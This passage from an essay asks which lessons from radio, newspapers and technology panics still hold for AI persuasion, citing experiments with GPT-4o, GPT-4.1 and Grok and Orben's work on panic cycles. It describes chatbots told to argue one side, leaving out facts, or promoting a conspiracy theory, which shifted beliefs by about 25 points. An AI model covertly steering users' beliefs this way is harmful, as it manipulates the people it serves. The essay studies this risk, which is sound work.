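The lesson that people learn a medium's tricks holds only if the tricks last longer than the learning takes. Visible flaws in AI content, such as extra fingers, often disappear before people have learned to spot them.

Knowledge of a persuader's motives stays useful longer than knowledge of its flaws. A customer who knows that shop assistants praise every coat can use that knowledge with a new assistant, however charming. Likewise, any future chatbot may have been told to argue for one side. Orchinik and Rand tested the same general warning with two models from different companies, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's newer Grok 4.5. People changed their opinions less in both experiments, though in the Grok experiment the result for the general warning alone narrowly missed statistical significance. That isn't much evidence, but it is what we would expect if the warning doesn't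 depend on the flaws of one model.

Constant exposure may also keep people from forgetting what they have learned. People who see banner ads every day keep practising how to ignore them, while players of a 15-minute game about fake news may never think of it again. This practice would help against open and frequent persuasion, but much less against an assistant that rarely pushes a view, or does it so gently that people never realise there is anything to learn.

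This lesson therefore partly holds as AI improves. What people learn about an AI model's current flaws will soon be out of date, but the habit of asking who instructed it and what it is leaving out could help them for decades.

### Institutions that vouch for sources

A newspaper that receives a video of a mayor taking a bribe can still ask who filmed it and look for other witnesses, however realistic AI video becomes. The lesson that trusted institutions can vouch for sources therefore holds even as the medium changes, as long as those institutions already exist.

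Trusted news sources can take a long time to build. American newspapers took much of a century to develop the norm of separating news from opinion, and readers had to learn which papers followed it. A country that already has trusted broadcasters and newspapers could start using them against AI fakes today, but one without them would have to build trust while the fakes improved, so the pace of AI progress would matter a great deal there.

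Vouching also works better for evidence than for arguments. A reporter can establish that a video is genuine, but knowing the source of a true fact doesn't reveal which other facts a chatbot left out. And if people come to trust their AI assistant more than any newspaper, the same assistant that persuades them will also be vouching for what it tells them.

### Rivals and owners

Opposing campaigns can offset each other while the technology improves, as long as they improve together. If the effect of a conversation grows by 1.1 points a year, a campaign with a six-month-old model would lose only about half a point per conversation. A much smaller audience would reduce its effect more, so rapid improvement makes this lesson less reliable mainly if the company with the best model also gains most of the users.

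In 1930s Germany, radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed once the Nazis took over the stations and rivals could no longer reach the audience. This is the main evidence that control of a medium matters more than the device.

That lesson holds up best. The company that runs a chatbot can change what it argues for in every conversation overnight, while the owner of a printing press could not change books already sold. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling the standard GPT-4o to promote a conspiracy theory instead of debunking it changed its effect on belief by almost 25 points. By comparison, the newer of the two GPT-4o releases was only 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. These figures come from different experiments on different subjects, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is very large.

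Open models are an exception, because nobody controls all the copies. For them, the question is instead who controls the channels that distribute their output, such as messaging apps and social media feeds.

### The record of false alarms

The remaining lesson is that early alarms about a new medium are usually exaggerated. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives the example of Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

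Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular, and people start to worry about its effect, usually on children.
2. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists begin again with the same basic questions, because they have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies.
4. Their answers come too slowly to guide policy, and then a newer technology draws everyone's attention.

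She finds the pattern in worries about radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. Some people conclude from such histories that the worriers are always wrong. The description of *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the think tank ITIF, blames "generations of fear mongers". On this view, alarm about AI persuasion follows the same pattern and will look just as silly in 80 years.

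A textbook formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how much this argument depends on treating AI as one more case of the same kind. Suppose people raised ten alarms about new media and all ten were false:

Chance that the next alarm is justified = (justified alarms + 1) ÷ (all alarms + 2) = 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 8%

But if none of the ten media resembled AI in the way that matters, there are no relevant cases, and the rule gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The formula doesn't determine which cases to count. AI can answer back and the earlier media couldn't, so ten false alarms about them are weak evidence about AI.

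The past alarms may not have been false either. Orben argues that panics subside because a newer technology arrives, so people stopped worrying about radio without anyone having shown that it was harmless. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* gives another reason fears fade, which is that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. People could get used to a harmful technology in the same way. The alarm about social media isn't settled. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) questions summaries that call the concern overstated on the basis of randomised trials, which tend to find small or conflicting effects.

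Most of Orben's cases also concern children's health and behaviour. Preston worried about nervousness and poor sleep, not about whether radio would change how adults voted. Radio did shift votes by a few percentage points, so people who worried about propaganda in 1933 were right to, even if they exaggerated its power.

Orben thinks it is "just a matter of time" before some future technology is truly harmful. Her later work with Matias includes AI among the technologies changing too fast for research to keep up.

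The history does contain a warning for people who think AI is different, because their predecessors thought the same about their own media. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, considered radio worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". She was right that parents couldn't keep broadcasts out of the house as easily as they could put a book on a high shelf, but the difference mattered less than she feared. Answering the objection therefore requires showing that something new about AI makes a measurable difference to the harm in question.

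AI persuasion partly passes this test. Randomised experiments have found that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in text conversation, which is much better evidence than Preston had for radio addiction. The same research found that most of the effect was gone after ten months, and outside experiments few people accept an invitation to talk to a political chatbot. Alarm about AI persuasion is better founded than most of the alarms in Orben's history, but the evidence doesn't justify the most extreme forecasts.

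Orben's account also gives reason to think that some lessons from earlier media carry over to AI. She thinks each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than people realise, and that researchers start again every time because they treat it as entirely new. She also accepts that the past is often too different from the future to give accurate predictions. One remedy she favours is to study what a technology lets people do instead of the device as a whole. Research on chatbots could then begin with what is known about canvassers, who also answer objections one person at a time, and about radio, which also brought a persuasive voice into the home every day. New experiments would concentrate on what neither could do, such as holding a million different conversations at once.
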